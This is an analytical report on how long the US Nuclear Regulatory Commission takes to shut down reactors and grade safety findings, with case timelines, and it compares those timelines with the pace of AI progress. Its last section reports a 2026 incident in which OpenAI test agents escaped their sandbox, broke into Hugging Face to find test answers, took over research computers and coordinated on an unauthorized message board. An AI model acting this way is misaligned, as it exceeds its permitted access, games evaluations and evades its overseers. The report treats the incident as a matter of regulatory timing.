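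The licensee does not have to report a single failed pump as a loss of a safety function if other equipment in the same system could have done the job. In the earlier example, the NRC might first hear about the pump from a resident inspector who had read the operators' log. But if the operators began a required shutdown at 06:00 on January 4, they would have to notify the NRC by 10:00.

In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to drop all of these reports except those for declared emergencies. NRC staff agreed to part of this six years later. Furstenau (2024), in *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants*, proposed dropping six kinds of report, including those for faults that could have disabled a safety function. Furstenau expected routine inspections and licensees' later written reports to keep the agency well enough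 informed. One staff member formally objected, partly because resident inspectors would have to gather more of the information themselves.

All six requirements were still in the regulations in July 2026. Furstenau's argument has weakened since 2024 because the NRC has cut the routine inspections that were supposed to fill the gap.

A report can lead the NRC to send an inspection team to the site, but it does not itself stop the reactor. NRC staff first assess how serious the event was, using different guidance from the one for coloring findings. This early assessment is designed to guide the NRC's response, not to choose a color. Managers can then send a special inspection team, or a larger team for a more serious event. If the team finds a performance deficiency, inspectors grade it afterwards through the usual process.

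### Confirmatory action letters

The NRC can use a confirmatory action letter when a licensee has already stopped its reactor, or is willing to, and the agency wants to make sure the reactor does not restart too soon. The letter records what the licensee has agreed to do. This can be quicker than an order because the two sides are not arguing about whether the reactor should be shut, and the NRC does not have to allege a violation or offer a hearing.

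The letter is also weaker than an order because it depends on the licensee's cooperation. The NRC expects the licensee to keep its commitments and to notify the agency if it cannot. If the licensee backs out, the NRC can order it to take the same steps, which gives licensees a good reason to agree. But when a licensee refuses to stop its reactor, NRC officials have to decide whether they have enough evidence for an order.

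### Orders that take effect at once

NRC officials can order a shutdown over the licensee's objections. eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders* lets the Commission modify, suspend or revoke a license, and senior staff officials can do so on its behalf. At Peach Bottom, the Executive Director for Operations issued the shutdown order, according to the NRC. A resident inspector can supply the evidence for an order but cannot issue one.

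The order has to describe either a violation or "potentially hazardous conditions or other facts" that justify it. The NRC can therefore issue one without showing that the licensee did anything wrong, which it has to show when it grades a finding.

Normally the order also gives the licensee a chance to ask for a hearing. The NRC can make the order take effect before any hearing only if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that the violation was willful. It must also state its reasons.

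The licensee must answer under oath within 20 days of the order's date, unless the order sets a different time, and can demand a hearing in its answer. Anyone else the order may harm also has 20 days to request a hearing.

In the meantime, the licensee can challenge the order's immediate effect by filing a motion, with supporting evidence, arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" instead of adequate evidence. NRC staff have five days to respond. The presiding officer can hear live witnesses, but neither side can use subpoenas or demand documents from the other at this stage. The regulation requires a decision "expeditiously" but sets no deadline.

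The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) states that the licensee must first produce evidence for its challenge, but NRC staff must still persuade the presiding officer that the order and its immediate effect are justified.

The reactor stays shut throughout the challenge, because the presiding officer cannot suspend the order while considering the motion. Even if the presiding officer sides with the licensee, the order remains in force until the commissioners decide. If the presiding officer upholds the order's immediate effect, that ruling is the agency's final decision on that question.

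The procedure can take longer if the NRC wants to change a plant's design or operation in a way that goes beyond existing requirements. The agency may then have to follow its "backfit" rules, which generally require it to analyze whether the change is justified. The analysis is not required if the change is needed to protect the public adequately or to bring the plant into compliance, or if the licensee consents.

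All this strongly favors stopping the reactor first and arguing afterwards. But an order takes immediate effect only once an official signs it, and the regulation sets no deadline for officials to decide whether to issue one. A mistaken shutdown could also cost a company a great deal of money.

### Peach Bottom: seven days from a tip to an order

On March 24, 1987, the NRC's regional office received information that operators had been sleeping in the control room of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Seven days later the agency ordered Unit 3 to shut down within 36 hours, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). Unit 3 therefore had to stop within about eight and a half days of the tip. Unit 2 was already shut down for refueling.

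The NRC acted before completing a full investigation. Stello (1988) explains in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* that investigators confirmed the allegations early in their work. They had learned that one or more control room staff had at times slept or otherwise neglected their duties during at least the previous five months, particularly on night shifts. Supervisors either knew or should have known.

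Stello, the Executive Director for Operations, also relied on the licensee's past record. In the order, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* quotes, Stello concluded that the company knew or should have known that its operators would not or could not follow the rules. The NRC no longer had reasonable assurance that the plant would run safely. The order took effect immediately, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission.

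That past record shows how long the slower methods had failed to solve the problem. Thomas Murley, who led the NRC's reactor office, described the record to Maryland's members of Congress in February 1988. One night in June 1985, an NRC inspector saw an operator at the Unit 3 controls with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator denied being asleep and said he had been trying to trick the inspector. The NRC held an enforcement conference, and the operator faced disciplinary action.

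A year later the agency issued a notice of violation and a $200,000 fine for a series of operator errors, after three other fines in 1983 and 1984. None of these actions stopped operators from sleeping on duty. But the earlier penalties helped the NRC by letting Stello argue that the company had already had chances to improve.

On-site inspection did not reveal how widespread the sleeping was, and some people at the plant questioned the inspectors' own behavior. *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room* (Gutierrez, 1987), an NRC lawyer's memo filed with Murley's briefing, records a phone call in which the licensee's lawyer passed on a rumor that an operator had twice had to wake an NRC inspector. This is weak evidence, because the lawyer had heard it from an investigator, who had heard it from an employee, who had heard it from the operator. A janitor separately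 alleged that two inspectors had been drinking coffee and socializing with operators who were away from their panels.

The investigators did not send their report to NRC staff until December 9, 1987, 253 days after the order. If the agency had waited for that report, Unit 3 could have run for another eight months with the same operators. Conferences with the operators followed in the spring of 1988. The NRC proposed fines in August 1988, more than 16 months after the shutdown.

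The order also meant that delay now kept the plant shut. Until then, the company could keep selling electricity while the NRC built a case, but now it had to convince the NRC that the plant was ready to restart. The company submitted a plan in August 1987, but the NRC thought it did not clearly connect the proposed changes to the causes of the problem or admit the failures of senior management. The company sent a revised corporate plan in November and replaced the plant's whole chain of operations managers.

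The commissioners voted 3 to 0 to lift the order in April 1989, two years after the shutdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The newspaper reported that 33 control room operators had slept or neglected their duties.

### Davis-Besse: an order that the NRC did not issue

The danger at Davis-Besse was much harder to see. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the reactor vessel's lid, or head, and hold equipment that moves the control rods. If a crack ran far enough around a nozzle, the pressure inside the reactor could blow it out and let cooling water escape. In 2001, after another plant found serious cracks in its nozzles, the NRC asked licensees about the condition of theirs.

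The NRC wanted the plants most likely to have cracked nozzles to inspect them by the end of 2001. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, the licensee of Davis-Besse, preferred to wait for its refueling shutdown the following spring. NRC staff prepared an order that would have shut down Davis-Besse by December 31, according to NIRS's *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, which is highly critical of the agency. They then compromised with the company and let the reactor run until February 16, 2002, another 47 days.

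In March 2002, while the reactor was shut down, workers found that acid in leaking cooling water had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the head. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold the pressure, had kept the cooling water in. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) calls this the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

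Davis-Besse's technical specifications prohibited any leak through the wall of the reactor's cooling system and required a shutdown within hours if there was one. But the plant's staff had not identified the leak, so they did not apply the deadline.

The NRC responded quickly once it knew about the hole. Its inspection team worked from March 12 to April 5, according to the NRC (2002). On March 13 the agency sent FirstEnergy a confirmatory action letter, under which the company needed NRC approval to restart the plant. The plant stayed shut until March 2004.

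The NRC took much longer to grade the finding and punish the company. It rated the finding Red in May 2003, about 14 months after the discovery. In April 2005, more than three years after the discovery, it proposed a $5.45 million fine, its largest ever. The damaged head was not in use during the delay because the reactor was already shut, and the company replaced the head before restarting.

### Why did the NRC let Davis-Besse keep running?

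In a December 30, 2002 report, the NRC's Inspector General concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about the financial effect on FirstEnergy, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*.

The commissioners rejected most of the report nine days later. Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, replied for them in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that one of the five findings was partly correct but the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He called the extra time a "slight delay".

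The agency also argued that critics were judging the decision in hindsight. According to Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002), staff had considered only the risk of cracked nozzles, and the NRC would have shut the plant immediately if it had known about the hole. This is a fair answer to the charge that officials knowingly left the plant running with a hole in the reactor head. It is a weaker defense of the delay, because the hole was found only after the reactor shut down for the inspection that staff had agreed to postpone.

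The GAO's auditors focused more on how the NRC had made the decision. The agency had no specific guidance on when to shut a plant, so staff used guidance meant for license changes, which they did not always follow. The auditors also thought the staff's risk estimate was too low. The NRC (2004) objected that a draft of the GAO report was not a balanced account of its actions.

In its September 2002 report, the NRC's own task force concentrated on why nobody had noticed the corrosion sooner. It concluded that the damage was preventable and that the NRC, the licensee and the wider industry had not properly followed up on earlier experience with leaks and corrosion.

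Staff could have worried about the cost of a shutdown, lacked good guidance and underestimated the danger all at once. It is hard to know how much each mattered, but a lack of legal power does not seem to have been the main problem, since staff had drafted an order.

The 47 days were only a small part of the delay. The head had been corroding for years while inspectors and plant staff did not recognize signs of the leak, so a shutdown on December 31 would have ended the danger sooner, but still very late. Even so, the extra weeks added a real risk, and the NRC accepted it without knowing how bad the damage was.

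### Stopping and grading are separate decisions

The NRC can stop a reactor without first grading a finding. It can do both in response to the same fault, but each decision requires it to answer different questions.

| | Ordering an immediate stop | Grading a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is it safe enough to let the reactor keep running? | How much did the licensee's mistake add to the danger? |
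| Must the licensee be at fault? | No | Yes |
| When can the licensee formally contest the decision? | After the order takes effect | Before the color is final, and sometimes on appeal |
| Time goal | None in the regulation on orders | 255 days for a potentially greater-than-Green finding |

The NRC could order Peach Bottom shut down once it knew that operators were sleeping and managers had not stopped them. It did not have to calculate how much this had raised the chance of core damage, which would have been hard. The detailed investigation could continue safely after the shutdown.

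Separating the decisions also helps officials grade faults well. If an order had to wait for a color, they would be under pressure to choose one before they understood the fault.

But how quickly the NRC issues an order depends on how soon its officials learn about the danger, judge the evidence sufficient and decide to act. At Peach Bottom, they had witnesses to ongoing misconduct, and the licensee had a poor record, so they issued the order. They could have issued the same kind of order at Davis-Besse but did not. There, they had to estimate the chance of cracks that nobody had looked for, while the company argued that it could safely wait.

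Technical specifications avoid some of this difficulty because officials do not have to decide, under pressure from a company, whether a particular fault justifies the cost of a shutdown. They work best for faults that engineers can describe in advance and operators can recognize, such as a pump that fails its test. If the specifications set no deadline for a danger, the NRC still has to persuade the licensee to shut down the reactor or be ready to order it.

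## How long did real cases take, and what is a fair overall estimate?

The NRC probably takes about eight months, or 35 weeks, to settle the color of a typical greater-than-Green finding and issue the notice of violation that goes with it. The cases with the fullest records took 28 to 64 weeks. The supplemental inspection usually ends more than a year after someone identified the problem. A shutdown can come within hours or days, but a fine that follows an investigation often takes a year and a half or more.

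The two cases with the fullest records are a failed valve at Browns Ferry in 2010, which the NRC rated Red, and an accident with a temporary crane at Arkansas Nuclear One in 2013, which it rated Yellow. Both were more serious than the White findings that make up most of the agency's recent cases. The White cases are a better guide to what usually happens, but fewer of their dates are easy to establish.

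### Browns Ferry: a valve that failed unnoticed

Browns Ferry Unit 1 has two loops of pumps and pipes that can flood the reactor with water in an accident and cool it after an ordinary shutdown. On October 23, 2010, the reactor was down for refueling when operators tried to use the second loop. The control room lights showed its valve as open, but no water was flowing to the reactor. The operators stopped the pump after 110 seconds and had the other loop running 16 minutes after the failed attempt, according to *Licensee Event Report 50-259/2010-003, Revision 2* (2012) from the plant's licensee, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). The valve's disc, which blocks or releases the water, had come off its stem and jammed shut.

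Most of the dates below come from the NRC's *Browns Ferry Nuclear 95003 Part 1 Inspection Public Exit Meeting* (2011), a set of slides for a public meeting.

| Event | Date | Days since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Valve last known to have worked | March 13, 2009 | 589 days before |
| Operators discover the failure | October 23, 2010 | 0 |
| NRC sends a preliminary "greater than Green" letter | February 9, 2011 | 109 |
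| Regulatory conference | April 4, 2011 | 163 |
| NRC issues the final Red color and notice of violation | May 9, 2011 | 198 |
| TVA appeals | June 8, 2011 | 228 |
| NRC upholds the Red color | August 16, 2011 | 297 |
| First part of the supplemental inspection begins | September 12, 2011 | 324 |
| NRC closes the Red finding | December 2013 | about 1,150 |
| Unit 1 leaves the fourth column | July 1, 2014 | 1,347 |

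The NRC decided the finding's color in 28 weeks, well within its current goal of 255 days. The fault had gone unnoticed for about three times those 28 weeks. Unit 1's license gave operators seven days to repair the loop and then 12 hours to stop the chain reaction, according to the NRC's *Final Significance Determination of a Red Finding, Notice of Violation* (2011). If they had known about the valve in March 2009, they would have had to fix it or stop the reactor within seven and a half days.

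TVA had a chance to find the fault even earlier. On October 31, 2008, it carried out a partial test that recorded the electric current drawn by the valve's motor. The recording contained evidence that the disc had come off, but TVA's procedure did not say what a passing result should look like, according to the NRC's *Browns Ferry Red Finding and Notice of Violation* (2011). TVA had also left the valve out of a more thorough testing program because it wrongly believed the valve never had to move in an emergency. (The loop still worked in March 2009, so the detached disc does not seem to have blocked the water at first.)

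The months of grading added little danger from the valve itself, because TVA repaired it before restarting the reactor, according to the NRC (2011). TVA also checked similar valves on all three units. It was still taking some apart to inspect them on April 29, 2011, more than six months after the discovery, but all turned out to be intact. TVA was also still planning changes to how the plant would cope with a fire. These mattered because the NRC had based the Red rating largely on fires that could disable the other loop.

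Much of the argument was about what TVA had done wrong. At the conference, the company blamed undersized threads that the manufacturer had cut in the late 1960s. It said there was no performance deficiency because it could not reasonably have found them. It also argued that water pressure would have lifted the loose disc in an accident, and that the finding should be Green.

The NRC changed its explanation twice. In its preliminary letter, it blamed poor design control and maintenance. By May, after seeing more evidence from TVA, it blamed the company's testing. TVA's appeal did not meet the NRC's conditions, but the agency ordered an independent review anyway, which brought the total to 42 weeks. NRC staff and industry experts disagreed about what the testing standard required, so the agency settled on a broader failure to make sure that motor-operated valves kept working, and it kept the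 finding at Red.

TVA also changed its account. In April 2011 it named only one root cause, the threads, but its revised report of February 2012 listed three, two of which explained why nobody had noticed the failure. The long argument may therefore have helped both sides understand the problem, but neither the repair nor the Red rating depended on settling that argument.

The follow-up took much longer than the grading. The NRC split its supplemental inspection into three parts. On August 22, 2013, almost three years after the discovery, it recorded TVA's promised improvements in its *Confirmatory Action Letter* (2013). It closed the Red finding that December, but several White results kept Unit 1 in the fourth column for about six more months, according to the NRC's *Mid-Cycle Assessment Letter for Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (2014). All three units eventually returned to normal oversight,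 for the first time in more than four years, the NRC said.

### Arkansas Nuclear One: a dropped generator part

On March 31, 2013, a temporary crane collapsed at Arkansas Nuclear One while moving a 525-ton stator, the stationary part of an electrical generator. The collapse killed one person and injured eight, according to the NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One* (2013). The stator damaged the turbine building and broke a water pipe for fighting fires. Unit 1 was already shut down for refueling, but it lost outside power for six days. The accident also shut down Unit 2's reactor, which had been running.

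Entergy, the licensee, had not properly reviewed a contractor's design calculation and had not tested the crane with a heavy enough load. The crane was temporary, so this fault had probably existed for a much shorter time than the one at Browns Ferry, and it became obvious as soon as the crane fell.

| Event | Date | Days since the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Crane collapses | March 31, 2013 | 0 |
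| First inspection team finishes | May 9, 2013 | 39 |
| Exit meeting for the follow-up inspection | February 10, 2014 | 316 |
| NRC sends preliminary Red (Unit 1) and Yellow (Unit 2) colors | March 24, 2014 | 358 |
| Regulatory conference | May 1, 2014 | 396 |
| NRC issues two final Yellow colors and a notice of violation | June 23, 2014 | 449 |
| NRC moves the plant to the fourth column | March 4, 2015 | 703 |
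| NRC reports on its comprehensive inspection | June 2016 | about 1,170 |

The NRC took 64 weeks to settle the colors, more than twice as long as at Browns Ferry. The follow-up inspection accounts for most of the difference. Its exit meeting came on day 316, while the NRC's 2023 guidance allowed 120 days for this stage. The remaining steps took 133 days, so if the inspection had finished in 120 days, the agency could have issued the final colors on day 253.

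The immediate danger ended long before then. By the time the NRC sent its preliminary letter, Entergy had repaired the damage, changed its procedures for heavy loads and arranged extra supervision for lifting the replacement stator, according to the NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One* (2014). But Entergy's investigation had not examined the company's supervision of its contractors, which the NRC thought had contributed to the accident. Weak supervision could have affected other jobs while the case was open.

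The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety regulator, acted faster. It issued citations and proposed fines against Entergy and three contractors on September 26, 2013, 179 days after the accident. It was examining how the companies had protected their workers, so it did not need to estimate the danger to the reactors.

The NRC's estimate for Unit 1 changed a lot after the conference. The figures below are the chance of core damage, given that the crane had fallen. They come from the preliminary letter and the NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One, Units 1 and 2* (2014).

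| Estimate for Unit 1 | Chance of core damage | Color |
|---|---|---|
| NRC, preliminary | 3.8×10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 2,600 | Red |
| Entergy, at the conference | 4.8×10⁻⁶, or about 1 in 210,000 | White |
| NRC, final | 6×10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 17,000 | Yellow |

The NRC and Entergy disagreed mainly about whether workers could have restored outside power in time if the emergency generators had failed. The NRC first assumed that workers would need six days and that the water would fall low enough to uncover the fuel after 96 hours. Entergy said the fuel would stay covered for 115 hours. It also pointed out that workers had rigged up a temporary connection after the real accident in 4.4 days (about 106 hours), which was within Entergy's limit but past the NRC's first one.

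The NRC accepted that workers could probably have done it in time, but put their chance of success at 90% rather than Entergy's 97% because a total loss of power would have made the work harder and more stressful. For Unit 2, the agency lowered its estimate in response to one of Entergy's arguments, but the finding was still Yellow.

These changes are good evidence that giving the licensee time to respond can make a color more accurate. A Red finding alone would have put Unit 1 in the fourth column. But the response took only the last three months of the case, so it does not explain why the NRC needed almost a year to reach a preliminary color.

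The plant reached the fourth column anyway. The NRC gave it another Yellow finding, for poor flood protection, on January 22, 2015 (*Arkansas Nuclear One, Units 1 and 2*, 2015), and moved it to the fourth column 41 days later. The agency carried out its comprehensive inspection in early 2016 and published the results that June (Dricks, *NRC Issues Comprehensive Inspection Report on Arkansas Nuclear One*, 2016). The plant was back in the first column by the time of the NRC's *Briefing on Results of the Agency Action Review Meeting*, which covered its performance in 2017.

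### White findings

White findings are much more common than Yellow or Red ones. In the three fiscal years through September 2025, the NRC cited 22 violations with White findings and reported none with Yellow or Red. Four more violations seem to have come with security findings, whose colors the agency does not publish. The NRC's summaries of White cases usually give the date of the notice of violation but not the date someone found the problem, so their timelines are less complete.

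| Plant and problem | Discovery or event | Preliminary color | Final color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry 2, operator did not follow procedures | December 2012 | – | Announced August 26, 2013 |
| Peach Bottom 2, operator used the wrong procedure | First half of 2022 | October 27, 2022 | Due by January 25, 2023 |
| Browns Ferry 1, emergency cooling system failed | July 12, 2022 | March 2, 2023 | April 2023 or later |
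| Waterford, poor maintenance instructions for an emergency generator | – | – | June 5, 2025 |
| Hope Creek, water in a generator's oil | – | – | September 4, 2025 |
| Watts Bar 1 and 2, faulty loudspeakers | – | September 25, 2025 | December 15, 2025 |

The older Browns Ferry case, from Unit 2, took between 34 and 38 weeks, depending on when in December 2012 the event happened. The NRC held a conference with TVA on July 24, 2013, and announced the White rating 33 days later. According to the NRC, the finding did not change the unit's level of oversight because it had already been increased.

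At Peach Bottom, an operator cut power to Unit 2's reactor protection system by following the wrong version of a procedure. The reactor tripped, and emergency systems had to maintain its water level. The unit was back at full power by July 1, 2022, and stayed at or near it for most of the next three months, according to the NRC's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Units 2 and 3* (2022). The reactor was running while the NRC was still deciding how serious the operator's mistake had been. The preliminary letter came at least 17 weeks after the event. If the agency then took the full 90 days it allowed itself, the total would have been at least 30 weeks.

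The 2022 failure at Browns Ferry involved parts that control the speed of a steam-driven pump, which can supply water even when the reactor is at high pressure. The preliminary letter came 233 days after the failure. The NRC says TVA replied in April, so the agency must have settled the color at least 263 days after the failure. This is probably the late Browns Ferry case that the NRC blamed partly on TVA's slowness in providing evidence. The agency could still have counted fewer days, because it credited its own inspectors with identifying the violation, and they may have done so after the failure on July 12. The repair did not have to wait for the NRC's decision, because the plant's technical specifications set their own deadline.

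The 2025 cases are more useful for estimating the later stages. At Watts Bar, the last stage took 81 days, even though that year's government shutdown began six days into it.

The NRC says Waterford had resolved its problems by the end of 2025, so its White finding closed no more than 209 days (30 weeks) after the final letter. Hope Creek's finding was still open then, 118 days after its final letter. These two cases suggest that the follow-up to a White finding can take four to seven months, though some plants take longer.

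The known dates do not show how long the grading took for V.C. Summer and South Texas Project Unit 2, the other plants in the second column for 2025.

### Which stage varies most

The NRC usually takes about three months to make a preliminary color final. This stage took 89 days for the Browns Ferry valve, 91 for the dropped stator and 81 for the Watts Bar loudspeakers, but 135 for the flood protection finding at Arkansas Nuclear One.

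The time before the preliminary letter varies much more. It was 109 days for the Browns Ferry valve, 233 for the 2022 failure at the same plant and 358 for the stator. In these cases, the NRC's speed depended mostly on how quickly inspectors could establish the facts and identify the licensee's mistake. A shorter reply period would have saved a few weeks at most.

More serious findings did not consistently take longer to grade. The NRC settled the Red finding at Browns Ferry faster than either of the White findings there with a roughly known timeline. Severity made a bigger difference after grading, when the plants with Red or Yellow findings faced years of inspections and improvements.

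### The estimate

The times in the table start when someone identifies the problem or, for an agreed or ordered shutdown, when the NRC receives strong evidence of danger.

| Result | Typical time | Basis | Slower cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown under license limits | 7 hours to 8 days | Rules: deadlines in technical specifications | A month or so, if the license allows a 30-day repair |
| Agreed or ordered shutdown | About 1 week | Case: Peach Bottom, 1987 | Davis-Besse ran for 47 days past the shutdown date in the NRC's draft order |
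| Preliminary color | 4 to 8 months | Cases: Browns Ferry, 2010 and 2022. Rule: interim goal of 165 days | 12 months at Arkansas Nuclear One |
| Final color with violation | 6 to 10 months | Statistics: yearly results against the 255-day goal. Cases: Browns Ferry | 15 months at Arkansas Nuclear One |
| Completed supplemental inspection | 12 to 18 months for a White finding | Rule: 180-day inspection goal. Cases: Waterford and Hope Creek | More than 3 years for the Red and Yellow cases |
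| Penalty after an investigation | 17 to 23 months | Statistics: 2024 enforcement times. Rules: investigation and enforcement goals | More than 3 years at Davis-Besse |

The range for shutdowns under license limits comes from the general seven-hour clause in the standard specifications and the limit of seven and a half days at Browns Ferry. These figures are the most reliable in the table because they are legal deadlines. The estimate for shutdown orders is the least reliable because it rests on one case, Peach Bottom in 1987, where the evidence was unusually clear. The NRC could take much longer if a licensee disputed the danger.

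The best single estimate for a final color is eight months. Between 2018 and 2022, most of the cases the NRC reviewed took longer than the goal of 255 days, or about 8.4 months. Since 2023 most have met the goal, so the typical time is now probably somewhat shorter. It is unlikely to be much shorter, because staff plan their work around the deadline and the White cases with known dates took about eight months or more. A licensee's appeal could add two or three months, as TVA's did.

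**Supplemental inspections.** A White finding takes an estimated 12 to 15 months, with eight months for grading and four to seven for follow-up. The top of the range allows for a slow licensee or a delay in assigning the finding's color. The worked example of a failed pump, which used the NRC's full time limits, came to about 16 months.

Red and Yellow findings need a separate estimate. The Browns Ferry finding took about 38 months to close. At Arkansas Nuclear One, the NRC took about as long just to publish the results of its comprehensive inspection. These periods include the time the licensees needed to improve the plants, so they are a poor measure of how fast the NRC works.

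The range for penalties assumes that an investigation takes the full 12 months the NRC normally allows. The lower figure adds the 147 days of the fastest investigated case in 2024, and the upper figure adds the agency's 330-day goal. A short investigation could bring the total down to about a year. The 1987 Peach Bottom case fits the range, since the NRC proposed fines about 17 months after the first tip.

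Enforcement can be much faster when the parties reach an agreement. In February 2014, the NRC reported two apparent violations at Browns Ferry involving inaccurate information about emergency staffing and an inappropriate change to the plant's license. TVA went to mediation on April 3, according to the NRC's *Confirmatory Order*. The NRC issued the order on May 1, 76 days after the inspection report, and agreed not to impose a fine.

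### How uncertain the estimate is

There are only a few cases here, and two of them have the best records partly because they were so serious. Serious cases get more staff and senior attention, which might speed them up, but they can also be more complicated. Browns Ferry and Arkansas Nuclear One fall on opposite sides of the eight-month estimate, so it is hard to tell which effect is stronger.

Most of these cases also predate the procedures the NRC introduced in April 2026, and none went through the whole process under them. The new option to skip the preliminary letter would probably have made no difference in the Browns Ferry valve or dropped stator cases, because both licensees had a lot to say.

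The choice of starting date can matter more than any of this. The same letter, the final Red decision on the Browns Ferry valve, came:

- 89 days after the preliminary letter
- 198 days after operators discovered the failure
- 787 days after the valve last worked
- 920 days after the test that contained evidence of the fault

The second figure is the fairest measure of how quickly the NRC graded a known problem. The third is closer to how long the public waited for an official judgment on a fault that already existed. Neither measures the danger well, which lasted up to 589 days before the discovery and had ended by the time the reactor restarted.

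## What could change in an AI deployment during a delay of that length?

If the current trend continued, the length of task that leading AI models can complete would grow about fivefold in the 255 days the NRC allows for grading a serious finding. The company responsible could also release several new models in that time. Companies and governments have sometimes stopped AI systems within hours or days, so halting an AI system does not have to take as long as grading a finding. But some of the harm an AI system does can continue after it stops running.

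### How far AI moves in 255 days

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. The tasks are largely in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months (109.6 days).

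255 ÷ 109.6 ≈ 2.33 doublings, and 2²·³³ ≈ 5

The best public models now reach about 27 hours, or roughly three and a half working days. Five times that is about three and a half working weeks. The table shows the same calculation for other delays in the reactor program.

| Reactor delay | Days | Growth in AI task length over that time |
|---|---|---|
| License deadline for stopping a reactor with a failed pump | 3.25 | 2% |
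| Peach Bottom, from the tip to the order | 7 | 5% |
| Goal for finishing the inspection | 120 | 2.1 times |
| Goal for the preliminary color | 165 | 2.8 times |
| Goal for the final color | 255 | 5 times |
| End of the supplemental inspection in the pump example | 495 | 23 times |

The last row assumes that the trend holds for well over a year, so it is more an illustration than a forecast.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable as a description of METR's tests. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would put the growth over 255 days between about 4.3 and 6 times. The time horizons themselves were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error could make them too long or too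 short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not rule out.

It is less clear how well the tests reflect ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. METR also found that models were weak on tasks that need judgment. When it asked models to design new AI tests, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

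Even if the fivefold figure is right, it does not mean AI becomes five times as dangerous. NRC analysts can estimate how much a broken pump changes the yearly chance of core damage, but nobody has a comparable way to estimate the chance of harm from the length of the tasks an AI can do. The same skill can help an attacker break into a computer network or help a defender find the weakness first. The danger also depends on what the system can access, who is using it and which safeguards are on.

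The trend also compares new models with older ones. A model does not become five times more capable while a regulator studies it, although its developer can update it or give it better tools. But the trend suggests that if a regulator took 255 days to grade a fault, developers would have released more capable models by the time it finished. A fault that could cause only minor trouble in a model that works alone for a day might matter much more in a successor that can work alone for weeks.

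Those successors arrive quickly. In the 255 days to December 5, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released at least three leading models, an average of one every 85 days: Claude Fable 5 in June, Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

This makes a fault in an AI model harder to grade than a fault in a pump. When the NRC settles the color of a finding, the plant usually still has the same type of pump and often the same maintenance program. By the time a regulator graded a fault in an AI model, most users might have moved to a newer one. If the new model didn't have the fault, the grade would have little practical use. But if the fault came from how the company trains or tests its models, it could have carried over into two or three successors before the regulator decided how serious it was.

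### A hypothetical case that starts on July 19

An incident from the summer of 2026 can be compared with the NRC's schedule. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, running them as agents that could carry out long tasks by themselves using software tools. Some got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI says that on July 19 agents also took control of some of the company's own research computers, and that the resulting alerts led to its response.

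The third column is a hypothetical in which an AI regulator counted July 19 as the identification date and used the NRC's time goals. The fourth column shows what happened.

| Day | Date | Hypothetical regulator | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | July 19, 2026 | Clock starts | OpenAI investigated alerts about its agents |
| 1 | July 20 | | OpenAI stopped the tests and contacted Hugging Face |
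| 2 | July 21 | | OpenAI told the public |
| 6 | July 25 | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved |
| 16 | August 4 | | State attorneys general wrote to OpenAI |
| 36 | August 24 | | Alabama announced a subpoena |
| 39 | August 27 | | An outside investigation had published its results |
| 87 | October 14 | | News came out that the EU had asked OpenAI for information |
| 120 | November 16 | Inspection ends | California sued OpenAI |
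| 138 | December 4 | | News came out that the EU planned a formal investigation |
| 165 | December 31 | Preliminary grade | |
| 255 | March 31, 2027 | Final grade | |

The outside investigation was much faster than the NRC's usual schedule, although the NRC's first team at Arkansas Nuclear One also happened to finish on day 39. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board (Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). But their task was narrow. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at July 7 to 13, so they did not settle how serious the events of July 19 were (METR's text, reposted in beSpacific, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They also had no power to make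 OpenAI do anything.

Government officials also began acting within weeks. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a letter on behalf of several states, and Alabama then subpoenaed the company for information, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California's suit, filed on the day the hypothetical inspection would have ended, alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That is only an allegation, and a court could take much longer than 255 days to decide the case.

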